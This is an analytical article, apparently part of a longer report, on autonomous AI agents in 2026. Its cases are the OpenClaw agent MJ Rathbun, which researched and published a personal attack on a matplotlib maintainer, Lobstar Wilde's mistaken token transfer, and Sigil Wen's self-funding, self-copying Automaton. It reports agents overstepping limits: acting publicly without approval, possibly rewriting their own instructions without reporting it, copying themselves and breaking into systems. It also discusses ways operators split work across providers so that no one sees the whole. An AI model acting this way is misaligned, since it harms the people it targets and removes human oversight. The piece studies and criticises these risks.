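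*Two Hours of War* recounts all this under the heading "Counterattack". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and collecting further incidents to argue for the rights of AI contributors. It reads like a campaign plan, though a language model that has started a war story will tend to continue it. The agent didn't carry out the campaign. By 12 February it had apologised in another post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", and promised to read projects' policies before contributing, but the attack stayed online.

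Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but it suggests that the post persuaded some people. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. According to 404 Media, the site admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the article.

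Shambaugh came through the attack fairly well, but he gives reasons why others might not. He knew at once that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he had hours free that day to write a reply.

### How the operator had set it up

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces much of their account. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

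The operator ran OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and gave the agent its own accounts. This was more careful than connecting it to a private email account, as many OpenClaw users did. If the agent had deleted files or fallen for a stranger's trick, the operator's data would have been safe. But this kind of setup protects only the operator. The agent needed the internet, a GitHub account and a website to do its job, and it used all three against Shambaugh.

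The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, perhaps for privacy or to avoid being cut off. A provider that might have noticed a campaign against one person would therefore have seen only part of it. The switching also makes it hard to tell which model wrote the attack.

The agent worked from scheduled tasks, and the operator had it create reminders for nearly everything: checking for mentions of its name, finding projects, changing code, opening pull requests and answering comments. They also told it to start a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read about it there instead of receiving messages. The operator therefore supervised the agent mainly through posts that anyone could read. They could have learned just as much from a private log, where a rant would have hurt nobody.

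The agent still sent messages, and the operator's replies were usually five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was in effect giving its operator a chance to approve its replies, and the operator told it to stop asking. The operator had given it an open-ended goal, public accounts, persistence and freedom to act without approval. The operator's account of what happened doesn't mention money.

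### The personality file

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, and several of its lines could have contributed to the attack. Shambaugh points to most of the lines below. The connection between each line and what the agent did is partly guesswork.

| Line in the file | What it may have contributed |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Treating a routine refusal as an injustice |
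| "Don't stand down" | Arguing with a maintainer instead of moving on to another bug |
| "Be resourceful", and ask only when stuck | Researching Shambaugh without checking with the operator |
| "Have strong opinions", and stop hedging | Stating guesses about his motives as fact |
| "Call things out" | Accusing him of hypocrisy |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Making the accusation in public |

But the file also contained instructions to be brief and to prefer "charm over cruelty", and its section "The Only Real Rule" began "Don't be an asshole". An agent that followed those lines would have written one polite sentence. Because the file contains instructions for both kinds of behaviour, anyone who knows the outcome can easily pick out lines that fit it. Évelyne, a reader who commented on Shambaugh's post, thought the attack was too unlike the file and the agent's other posts, and suspected that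 a person had been role-playing through the agent.

The instructions missing from Rathbun's file may have mattered as much. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full the default SOUL.md from April 2026, which tells the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file had neither line. Its one real rule also covered leaking private information, and was followed by the words "everything else is fair game". The default may have been different in February, so it isn't certain that anybody deleted the cautious lines. But an agent without such lines, whose operator keeps telling it not to ask, has been given little reason to stop before publishing.

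The file was a page of plain English that many programmers would have found funny. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and no jailbreak, meaning text designed to get a model past its training to refuse harmful requests, often through layers of role-play or odd strings of symbols. OpenClaw itself recommends rules like "have a take" and "call out bad ideas early", though it also warns that the tone should suit public replies.

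ChaosGPT acted like a villain because its operator told it to. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, a person can cause this kind of harm without meaning to and without any skill at evading safeguards. A provider would also have trouble catching it, because there would be no jailbreak to detect and each step was ordinary by itself. People look up other programmers' public work, write angry blog posts and link to them every day.

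Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked on their websites. Another reader replied that someone who wanted a hit piece would instead ask for an emotional response to discrimination, and would probably get it. That seems right, and the agent's text already described its rejection as discrimination.

### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or saw it happening and approved, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. The AI Incident Database lists the case with the word "allegedly".

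The best-known evidence is the timing of the account's activity, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract from GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. No person keeps that up, so software was almost certainly running the account. But an operator could have told it to write a blog post about Shambaugh at any point in those 59 hours, and the GitHub record would look the same, so the timing is almost no evidence of whose idea the attack was.

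The evidence from the writing has the same limitation. The attack has the dashes, bold type and short leading questions common in AI text, and the agent did its research and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could. The operator's account has spelling mistakes and a wandering argument, and its different kind of apostrophe suggests that they wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. This shows that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the account.

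The evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack is weaker. Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and that an operator had no reason to expect the post to become famous. He also thinks an attentive operator would have removed the attack after the apology, but an operator who enjoyed the attack would have left it up too.

He also counts a comment in which the agent wrote that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident. But in the same comment the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and when Shambaugh first reported the comment, he called it confused and advised against relying on it.

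The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. One denial was published as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest the operator probably meant "did not". Nobody can check the operator's account. Shambaugh has no logs except the activity on GitHub, so he lacks the messages between operator and agent during the first eight hours, which would probably settle the question. A later post on the agent's blog contains nearly the same personality file, but this isn't independent confirmation because the operator could post there too.

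Money may also have been a motive. Someone created a RATHBUN memecoin within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunists did it, which is plausible because strangers had done the same to Tee-Hee-He.

His 75% seems reasonable, although much of it depends on statements from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny responsibility. His 5% for a human impostor may be too high. He supports it by citing Li's study of Moltbook, whose timing test can mistake unattended agents for ones that people are prompting.

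The line between his two main possibilities is also less clear than his percentages make it seem. An operator can, without ordering an attack, repeatedly tell an agent to respond however it wants and then choose not to look at the response.

Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the people attacked, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the next case. If the operator ordered the attack, the danger comes from people who want to hurt somebody, but if the agent attacked without orders, every careless operator is a danger as well.

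### Who wrote the file?

Shambaugh divides his 75% between two versions but doesn't give separate odds for each. In version 1-A, the operator wrote the file much as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence. In version 1-B, the agent gradually made its own file combative by editing it, as OpenClaw allows. He suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others.

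The operator favoured drift as the explanation. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, and they said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. But the free-speech line has "1st ammendment" and the line about a programming God has "Your" for "You're", mistakes that people make often and language models rarely. The agent could have copied these phrases from somewhere, but the operator more likely typed them. The file also contained an instruction to inform the user of any changes, so if the agent did make them, either it failed to report them or the operator didn't pay attention.

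Other lines do look machine-written. In the passage on calling things out, "you" means the user and "I" means the agent, the reverse of the rest of the file, as though a model had only partly rephrased an instruction. It is therefore plausible that a person and a model each wrote parts of the file, but the two lines with the clearest signs of a human author are also among those most likely to have led to trouble. An earlier copy of the file would show who added what. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, but the operator's account didn't include it.

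### Testing what a personality file does

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week to see how much the agents' settings affected what they wrote. One agent had the default settings, four had different personality files, and four had different operating rules, which set high or low autonomy, with or without a memory. These nine ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other four ran on different models. A timer woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions each.

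The researchers measured the length of posts and comments, and counted phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", relative to the number of sentences.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 10.8% |
| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 3.2% to 32.7% |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6% to 20.2% |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 4.8% to 7.0% |

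Personality made the most difference. The Contrarian agent, whose file contained the instruction to express whatever view nobody else had, used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the default agent. Permission to act freely had much less effect on this measure. The two high-autonomy agents scored 6.3% and 5.8%, and the two cautious ones scored 4.8% and 7.0%.

These results give some support to the explanation based on the file. A page of plain English can make an unattended agent much more argumentative, with no jailbreak and no change of model. But part of the effect is unsurprising, since the tersest agent's file contained the advice that one precise sentence beats a paragraph. Each prompt that woke the personality agents also reminded them to follow their SOUL.md, which probably increased the file's effect. The agents on other models got a different prompt than the default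 agent did, so the comparison between models is less reliable. The researchers ran only one agent per setting, so they can't tell how much two identical agents would have differed by chance.

The larger gap is that disagreeing with somebody is different from attacking them, and the study didn't measure attacks. Contrarian's file even forbade personal ones. The study also can't help decide between Shambaugh's two versions, because the researchers prevented every agent from editing its own SOUL.md. They wanted to avoid the drift they believed the Rathbun case had documented, though Shambaugh offers drift only as a possibility. A direct test would give the Rathbun file to many agents on several models, reject their code, and count how many attack the person who rejected it.

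### Six more days

The agent told its operator early on about the negative reaction to its comment on the pull request. The operator says they replied only, "you should act more professional". At some point they may also have told the agent to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing, but the only source for that is the agent's own muddled comment.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. During that time it kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results, while Shambaugh publicly asked its owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The attack was still online after the apology, though the operator could have deleted it in a minute. Rathbun's operator kept the agent running despite knowing that it had upset people, whereas ChaosGPT's run didn't show whether its operator would have stopped the program once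 something began to work.

The operator never explained the delay. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it. Fear may also explain why they stayed silent, since they complained about "the mob" and coming forward would have meant admitting to the whole thing. But it doesn't explain why they left the agent running, because they could have switched it off without telling anyone.

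When the operator did write to Shambaugh, the apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

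## February 2026: agents told to earn money or stop

MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent accounts and freedom to act but, as far as anyone knows, no money. By contrast, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave $50,000 to Lobstar Wilde, an agent he ran as a personal experiment with OpenClaw and named after Oscar Wilde. On 20 February 2026, he announced on X that the agent had a wallet and instructions to make no mistakes. Its task, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, was to turn the money into $1 million.

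Pash had been more careful at first. For weeks, the agent could read and write but couldn't spend money or contact anyone except him, he explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. This made it harmless, he writes, "but harmless is boring and I got bored." He then added the wallet, an X account, web search and access to trading services, and told the agent to be itself and have fun. His write-up never mentions the $1 million target, which may have been more of a slogan for the audience than a goal the agent worked towards.

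Within hours, the agent had an income from a memecoin rather than from its own trading. Strangers created the coin, called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive a fee from every trade. Pash thinks the agent then picked up a new habit from reading Georges Bataille, who argued that people must squander excess wealth. When somebody begged in its replies, it bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and mocked them in public. Pash was delighted, because the beggars got money, the audience was entertained, and the trading sent fees back to the wallet.

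### How the agent sent everything

On 22 February Pash noticed that the agent had sent no heartbeat for over six hours. The model had requested a tool with a name longer than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected any text containing a name that long. The faulty tool request stayed in the agent's history, so every later request to the provider failed too.

When a history gets too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save anything important to its files, then has the model summarise the history. But every request to the model was failing, so it couldn't produce a summary, and Pash had to start a new session. SOUL.md and the agent's notes survived because they were files, but the fact that strangers had given the agent 5% of all LOBSTAR was only in the discarded conversation, because the agent had never written it down.

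He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it recovered its character and its habit of paying beggars, but not what its wallet held. Then a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, the Solana network's currency, worth about $320. By Pash's account, the agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from that purchase and sent them.

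ForkLog reports a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from a wallet service and sent 52.439 million. Such services often give balances as whole numbers with no decimal point, so a program has to insert one in the right place.

The agent sent its entire holdings. If it had meant to send 52,439 tokens and slipped by three decimal places, the amount would have matched the whole wallet only by a remarkable coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for the match, but not for why the agent accepted a balance about a thousand times too large, since $300 bought between 35,000 and 65,000 tokens at that weekend's prices. Both explanations may be partly right. If the agent had forgotten the gift and also misread 52.439 million as 52,439, the balance would have looked like a $300 purchase.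 Anyone with the session's logs could check whether this happened.

### Three prices for one mistake

The agent announced that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars and had given away "a quarter million dollars" instead. This announcement is the source of the $250,000 figure, but not a very good source, since the man had asked for 4 SOL, not $4. ForkLog also used $250,000, but added that the tokens were worth $440,000 by the time it published. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as their value when the agent sent them, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) has the same figure. Pash rounds it up to $450,000. The figures most likely differ because the price rose quickly after the transfer and people looked it up at different times.

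The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000, or 16% of their quoted value. If he sold them into a single pool of the kind many memecoins use, that is about what the pool's pricing formula predicts for such a large sale, and the sale would have pushed the price down to 0.16², or under 3%, of where it started. ForkLog reports that the price dropped on the sale and then recovered quickly.

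The $40,000 is probably the best estimate of what the agent gave away, because it couldn't have sold the tokens quickly for much more. Strangers, not Pash, had supplied the tokens. His own stake was in SOL, which the mistaken transfer didn't touch.

He may even have made money overall. People calling the agent an idiot drew more attention to the coin, and the resulting trades paid fees into the agent's wallet. SolanaFloor reports $42 million of trading within 24 hours. The wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend, though Pash doesn't say how much of that was in LOBSTAR. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The public record proves the transfer and the sale, but not anyone's intentions. An honest mistake seems more likely, because Pash's explanation is detailed, mundane and embarrassing for a professional.

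The agent then started hiring people. It sent a man in Washington to sit at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, and a woman in Málaga to ask a stranger on the beach what she was waiting for. Others had to write a poem or throw a stone into a river. It paid about $500 for each task (in LOBSTAR, according to ForkLog) and turned down three people who had faked their evidence with AI images or search results. Most of the errands were harmless, but the agent also told a man in Utah to walk towards a mountain until walking became climbing, and he climbed a peak in the snow.

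ForkLog reports that Kevin Xu, head of a company called Alpha AI, had earlier given an OpenClaw agent a portfolio and the same $1 million target. That agent produced over 3,000 reports and 12 new algorithms but lost everything, according to ForkLog, which provides no trading records. Lobstar Wilde did better because people paid for the spectacle, so its results don't show that an agent can invest.

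### Sigil Wen's Automaton

Pash could have kept paying for Lobstar Wilde's model even if the agent had lost all its money. Sigil Wen wanted an agent that would have to pay for itself. On 17 February he announced on X that he had created one, and claimed it was the first AI to pay for itself, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes the post and identifies Wen as a Thiel Fellow, one of the young founders supported by the investor Peter Thiel. Wen used the name Web 4.0 for his vision of an internet where most users are AIs.

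His program is called Automaton, and its code is public. According to Conway Research's *Automaton* documentation, a person starts the program and enters a name, the wallet address of the agent's creator and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's first instructions. The program then generates its own wallet and uses a signature from it, instead of a name and a bank card, to get an access key for Conway Cloud.

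Wen's service Conway Cloud rents computers and language models to agents, which pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to stay worth one dollar. The payments use a recent standard called x402, in which a server answers a request with a price and the program that made the request pays it. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, traces the idea to a "payment required" code that web engineers defined 28 years ago and hardly anyone used.

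After that the agent runs an ordinary loop with a heartbeat. It can type commands on its rented computer, register web addresses, put services online and move money. It also writes its own SOUL.md. The program sorts the agent into one of four survival tiers by its remaining credit:

| Tier | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | A leading model and a fast heartbeat |
| Low compute | A cheaper model, a slower heartbeat and no inessential tasks |
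| Critical | As little use of the model as possible, while the agent looks for any income |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

An automaton can also edit its own source code, install tools and change its heartbeat while running. If it does well, it can rent a second machine, fund a new wallet, write a genesis prompt and start a copy. The copy has its own balance and must also cover its own costs. In a position note on the project, COAI points out that the copies inherit the constitution but develop their own survival strategies.

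The constitution has three laws, in order of priority. The first forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically, and it outranks the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that others choose to pay for. The third forbids deception, but under it the agent owes nothing to strangers and should guard its strategy and instructions against manipulation. That last requirement addresses the kind of manipulation that worked on Freysa, though a clever enough message may still get past it.

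### Which rules the software enforces

Conway Research's documentation presents all of these as features of one system, but very different things hold them in place.

| Rule | What holds it in place |
|---|---|
| The agent stops at a zero balance | Conway Cloud sells nothing without payment |
| It gets a cheaper model when credit is low | Code in the agent's own program |
| The program logs and limits its changes to itself | Code in the agent's own program |
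| It can't edit the constitution | Code that treats the file as protected |
| It must not harm, spam or deceive | Text that the model reads |
| It must do honest work | Text that the model reads |

The rule about money is the strongest because somebody outside the agent enforces it. An automaton that rewrote its program to ignore a zero balance would still get no computing time. Even this rule has an exception, since the software includes a command that lets the creator add funds.

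The rules in the agent's own program are weaker, because the agent can edit that program. According to the documentation, the agent can't modify protected files, but the documentation doesn't cover whether that holds if the agent skips the official editing tool and runs a command directly. The creator's right to inspect every change helps only if the creator uses it.

The constitution is the weakest part. The project calls it immutable, but the protection only keeps the text from changing, and the model may still act against it. If an automaton has $3 left and the model decides to send 10,000 unwanted advertisements, that breaks the second law, which forbids spam, but none of the controls the documentation describes checks a message for spam before it goes out. The description of the critical tier, in which the agent looks for "any path to revenue", is also hard to reconcile with a law that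 allows only honest work. And anyone can delete the laws from their own copy before starting it, because the licence lets them change the code.

### How long an agent lasts

How long an automaton survives depends on its balance B, daily cost c and daily income r. If c is greater than r, it lasts B/(c − r) days. The numbers below are invented. An automaton with $60 that spends $5 and earns $2 a day loses $3 a day and lasts 20 days.

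The survival tiers can make the money last longer. Suppose the program switches to a cheaper model when $15 remains, and the daily cost falls to $2.50. The first $45 lasts 15 days, and if the agent still earns $2 a day, the last $15 lasts another 30. But a cheaper model will probably do worse work. If income drops to $1 a day, the last $15 lasts only ten days, for a total of 25. If the cheaper model costs less than the agent earns, the agent can keep running indefinitely while achieving very little.

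An agent can also be profitable on average and still run out of money. For example, an agent that spends $4 a day and has a one-in-ten chance each day of making a $50 sale would make an average profit of $1 a day. If it starts with $40, it can last ten days without a sale, so about 35% of such agents (0.9^10) would run out of money before their first sale. The survivors would look skilful even though every agent had the same ability.

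Funding copies is much harder for an agent than keeping itself running. A population grows by itself only if each agent funds, on average, more than one copy that survives to do the same. Suppose a copy needs $60, a successful agent earns $1 a day after costs, and one copy in ten succeeds. If each successful agent funds five copies, it leaves half a successor on average, so 1,000 successful agents leave 500, then 250, then 125. Funding 12 copies each would leave 1.2 successors and make the population grow by 20% a generation, but it would take each agent 720 days of steady profit.

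Copies may inherit a good strategy from their parent, which would raise the success rate, but they would also compete with the parent. If an agent profits from mistaken odds on a betting site, ten copies that spot the same mistake have to share roughly the same winnings.

A population of agents can stay large without supporting itself if people keep starting new ones. If each generation leaves half as many successors but people add 1,000 new agents every generation, the population settles at 2,000. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from the number of running agents whether they earn enough to support themselves.

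### Thousands running, but how many earning?

The main evidence of Automaton's success came from Wen himself, two days after his announcement. According to TBPN Digest, he said that thousands of automatons were continuously checking GitHub for the latest version of the program and deciding for themselves whether to upgrade. He also said he was loading server credit $1,000 at a time, the agents were using it up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards.

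The claim about numbers is plausible. A program that checks for updates leaves a trace, his essay had drawn five million views, and anyone could start an agent by typing a few commands. But contact with GitHub shows only that a program is running, and one person can run hundreds of copies. The credit cards count against the project's main promise, because if Wen was paying for the servers, the agents that used them weren't yet covering their own costs.

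Wen was vague about the agents' income. He said that agents with a profitable approach, whether betting on Polymarket or selling software, wouldn't advertise it, just as human traders don't. That is a fair reason to hide a method, but it doesn't explain the lack of totals. Each automaton registers its identity on a public cryptocurrency network and is paid into a wallet there, so Wen could have published each wallet's income and costs without revealing the strategies. Those figures would still need careful checking, because a payment from a customer looks the same as a gift from the creator.

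Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a fairly sympathetic article, concluded that Conway Cloud had yet to prove itself at any meaningful scale. SourcePulse's *automaton*, a page that tracks software projects, shows 4,524 GitHub stars about three months after the launch, but stars measure interest rather than earnings. As of October 2026, the central claim remains unproven, as no public record appears to show an automaton that covered its costs for long or a copy that survived on its own earnings. Some automatons may have done so without being reported, but Wen had good reason to publicise a success.

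Dutchaiagency, a similar experiment by other people, gives a more detailed picture of failure. Its operators publish a counter that reads their agents' wallet balance from the public network. The agents entered three programming contests, offered to review strangers' code for $25 or fix a bug for $60, and opened a social-media account that got three followers. The project reported no income and one dollar of spending. It shows that an agent can do a fair amount of work and still find no customers, but it is a single small case on different software, so it doesn't tell us how automatons did.

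### Buterin's objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Wen's announcement on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." Ethereum supplies much of the technology behind Automaton's wallets and identities, so the criticism came from someone Wen's audience respected. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the beginning of the post.

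Buterin's main objection was to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that a system that acts for longer without human correction is more likely to pursue the wrong thing. Buterin thought that for now the result would just be slop, or worthless machine-made content. He argued that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, the same approach maximises the risk of an irreversible outcome that even Wen would regret.

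Automaton does have one source of feedback, which is money. If nobody pays for what an agent does, the agent stops, and Wen's documentation treats this as a test of whether it creates value. Revenue can be a good measure of a web service that customers can try and leave, but it doesn't measure harm to anyone who isn't a customer. An agent that earns $10 by annoying 10,000 people passes the test, and so does one that wins a bet at someone else's expense. Lobstar Wilde's weekend is a worse example, because the agent made a mistake worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper and earned more fees as a result.

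Bankless makes the related point that Automaton is designed to survive, not to complete any particular task. An analysis on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC raises the question of whether this will distort an agent's incentives. It could, even if the model doesn't fear death, because an instruction to avoid a zero balance makes every source of money relevant to the goal, including those the constitution forbids. Conscience, neighbours and the police help keep most people who need to earn a living from turning to crime, whereas an automaton has only its constitution, a page of text, to restrain it.

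Buterin also objected to calling such an agent sovereign when its model comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. He was mostly right about the facts. Conway Research lists Claude, GPT and Gemini models, whose owners set the terms of use, though it also offers the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agents also depend on Conway Cloud, for which Wen buys the servers, so an automaton may have sole use of its wallet and still need several companies to keep serving it.

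An agent that depends on a central provider is less independent than Wen claims, but that dependence also lets somebody stop it. If Wen moved every agent to open-weight models on scattered machines, he would answer Buterin's second objection but make the first one worse. Buterin can consistently hold both views because he doesn't want independent agents of either kind. In 2025 he contrasted "independent self-replicating intelligent life" with the AI he prefers, "mecha suits for the human mind", which make a person stronger and leave that person in charge. He also thinks AI will advance very fast whatever anyone does, so people should work on its direction rather than its speed.

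### Wen's case for building in the open

Wen's defence, as TBPN Digest summarises it, is that autonomous agents are coming anyway and that it's safer to build them in public, where the community can watch them develop, than in private. He said this in an interview on the day of Buterin's post, though not necessarily in reply to it. Nader Dabit, who works with developers in the cryptocurrency business, made a looser version of this argument. According to Bankless, he argued that most people who had advanced the field did so by releasing something strange before anybody understood why it mattered.

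This point has some merit. Public code let outsiders find out how the tiers work and how little supports the constitution, which they couldn't have done with a secret project. It also fits thezvi's argument about Auto-GPT that people should encounter the problems of agents while the agents are still weak.

But Wen published the code but not the results. The community can read the program, but only an automaton's creator has the right to inspect what it does, and Wen expects successful agents to hide their methods. Early experience protects people only if somebody collects it, and a public list of failures and complaints would have done more for safety than running another thousand agents. By that standard, the dutchaiagency project, with its three followers and public balance, was more open than Wen's.

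Publishing the code also gives it to people who wouldn't have written it themselves, including anyone who wants the version without the laws. Wen compares building in the open only with building in secret. He leaves out the option Bankless prefers, which is to run such agents in controlled settings and publish what happens. That would give up the chance of finding real customers and most of the excitement, but it would keep most of the knowledge.

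*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) had argued a year earlier against building any agents of this kind. It defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code beyond constraints set in advance. Its main claim is that risks to people grow as a user gives up more control, so semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Automaton comes close to that definition because it can rewrite its own program, although its protected files and limits on changes constrain it somewhat. Lobstar Wilde, Pash's agent, fits the definition less well. It lost its tokens through an ordinary transfer, which it could have made without being able to write code. A ban based on writing code would therefore miss some of the agents most likely to lose or misuse money.

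The broader claim about control is better supported. While Pash's agent was in its box it could harm nobody, and each thing he gave it created a new way for something to go wrong. But he could have kept some control without approving everything. The agent's usual gifts and errands cost $500 or less, so he could have used ordinary code to hold any gift worth over $1,000 until he confirmed it. The agent would still have been free to read philosophy, mock beggars and send people up mountains, and the rule would probably have interrupted Pash once that weekend.

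## Since spring 2026: who can stop a released agent and who answers for it

In February 2026, a model provider accidentally stopped Lobstar Wilde for over six hours by rejecting its requests. Four other parties can normally stop an agent.

| Who | What they can do | How soon it works | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | End the program | At once | Absence, or curiosity about what happens next |
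| Model provider | Cancel the access key | On the next pass through the loop | A second provider, or an open-weight model |
| Server host | Switch off the rented computer | At once | Copies elsewhere, or a computer the operator owns |
| Account platform | Suspend the account | At once, on that site only | New accounts, or an agent that passes for a person |
| Bank or currency issuer | Freeze the money | When prepaid credit runs out | Currencies that no company controls |

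These times cover only the act of stopping the agent. Somebody first has to notice the agent, find the right key or account and decide to act, which usually takes longer. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator has the most power to stop an agent, since they can end the program, cancel the keys and close the accounts in one afternoon. But operators can disappear. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents a thought experiment about agents whose owners have died, lost their keys or belonged to a group that drifted apart. Nothing on a cryptocurrency network marks the change, so the agent goes on earning and paying its bills. Hu and Fangting call such an agent feral and compare it to domestic cats living wild, which kill over a billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters,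 not because anything has gone wrong with them.

A model provider is better placed than the other companies to notice trouble, because everything the model reads goes through the provider's computers. The provider sees less if the operator spreads the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and nothing if the operator runs an open-weight model at home.

The host of a rented computer can switch off even a trusted execution environment like Tee-Hee-He's, because the host supplies the electricity. An agent on an old desktop at home has no host, but anyone who unplugs the computer, even by accident, can stop it.

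Programs stored on a cryptocurrency network are harder to stop because thousands of computers run them together. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, a 2016 Ethereum project that people could halt only by changing the entire network, against the wishes of some of its users. A large language model is far too big to run this way. An agent can keep its money and registration on such a network, but its model has to run on ordinary machines that somebody can switch off.

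A platform can block agents only from its own site. When Moltbook reset its keys after the security failure, every agent lost access to Moltbook but could still read its owner's email.

Freezing an agent's money can also stop it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that agents' automatic payments rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, and that the main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze these tokens and do so when sanctions require it. Automaton uses stablecoins too. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. An agent may also keep running after a freeze. With $60 of prepaid credit and spending of $5 a day, it would run for another 12 days. Hu and Fangting observe that anybody can later revive an agent that has run out of money by sending it more.

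### The June review of "unstoppable" agents

Allen and colleagues wrote their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group drawn from several universities and companies. The University of Bern (2026) announced it on 8 June, and the researchers revised it in August. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, said that naively combining AI and cryptocurrency "can be like soldering Jell-O".

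The survey has three paragraphs on Unstoppable Autonomous Agents, which it defines as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". They may also have wallets, social-media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require these. Somebody could deploy such an agent specifically to persist, perhaps maliciously, or an ordinary agent could escape its sandbox and copy itself. An enthusiast would most likely produce one in the first way.

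Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reports the survey's conclusion that a wallet lets an agent pay without getting approval for each payment, but doesn't make the model smarter or harder to shut down. This contradicts much of the advertising from the token boom.

The evidence for the danger is mixed. Allen and colleagues cite research in which models made a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. But they write that copying onto outside computers "remains out of reach", citing another study in which models could do many of the steps, such as setting up rented machines, but couldn't complete the whole sequence. The models had particular trouble with identity checks.

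That second finding comes from models released in early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The laboratories' own accidents also make it less reassuring. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, and how Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. Breaking into a computer is different from settling there and staying hidden, but a model that can get in without permission doesn't have to pass a rental company's identity check.

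The passage ends with an open research question about how to detect and shut down such agents on networks where nobody has the authority to intervene. It proposes no defence. The survey's proposals are in the previous passage, which covers agents in general. One is to limit beforehand how much and how often an agent can pay. Another is a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent's permissions if it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. Allen and colleagues prefer these to reputation scores because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and nobody can reverse its payments.

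According to DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*, the wallets that the exchange Coinbase offers for agents already let developers set spending and rate limits. These limits would suit an operator like Pash, who wanted entertainment and not a loss. They would do little about somebody who wants an agent nobody can stop, because that person would choose a wallet without them. Limits would bind such a person only if they were built into services that every agent needs.

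### How close any agent has come

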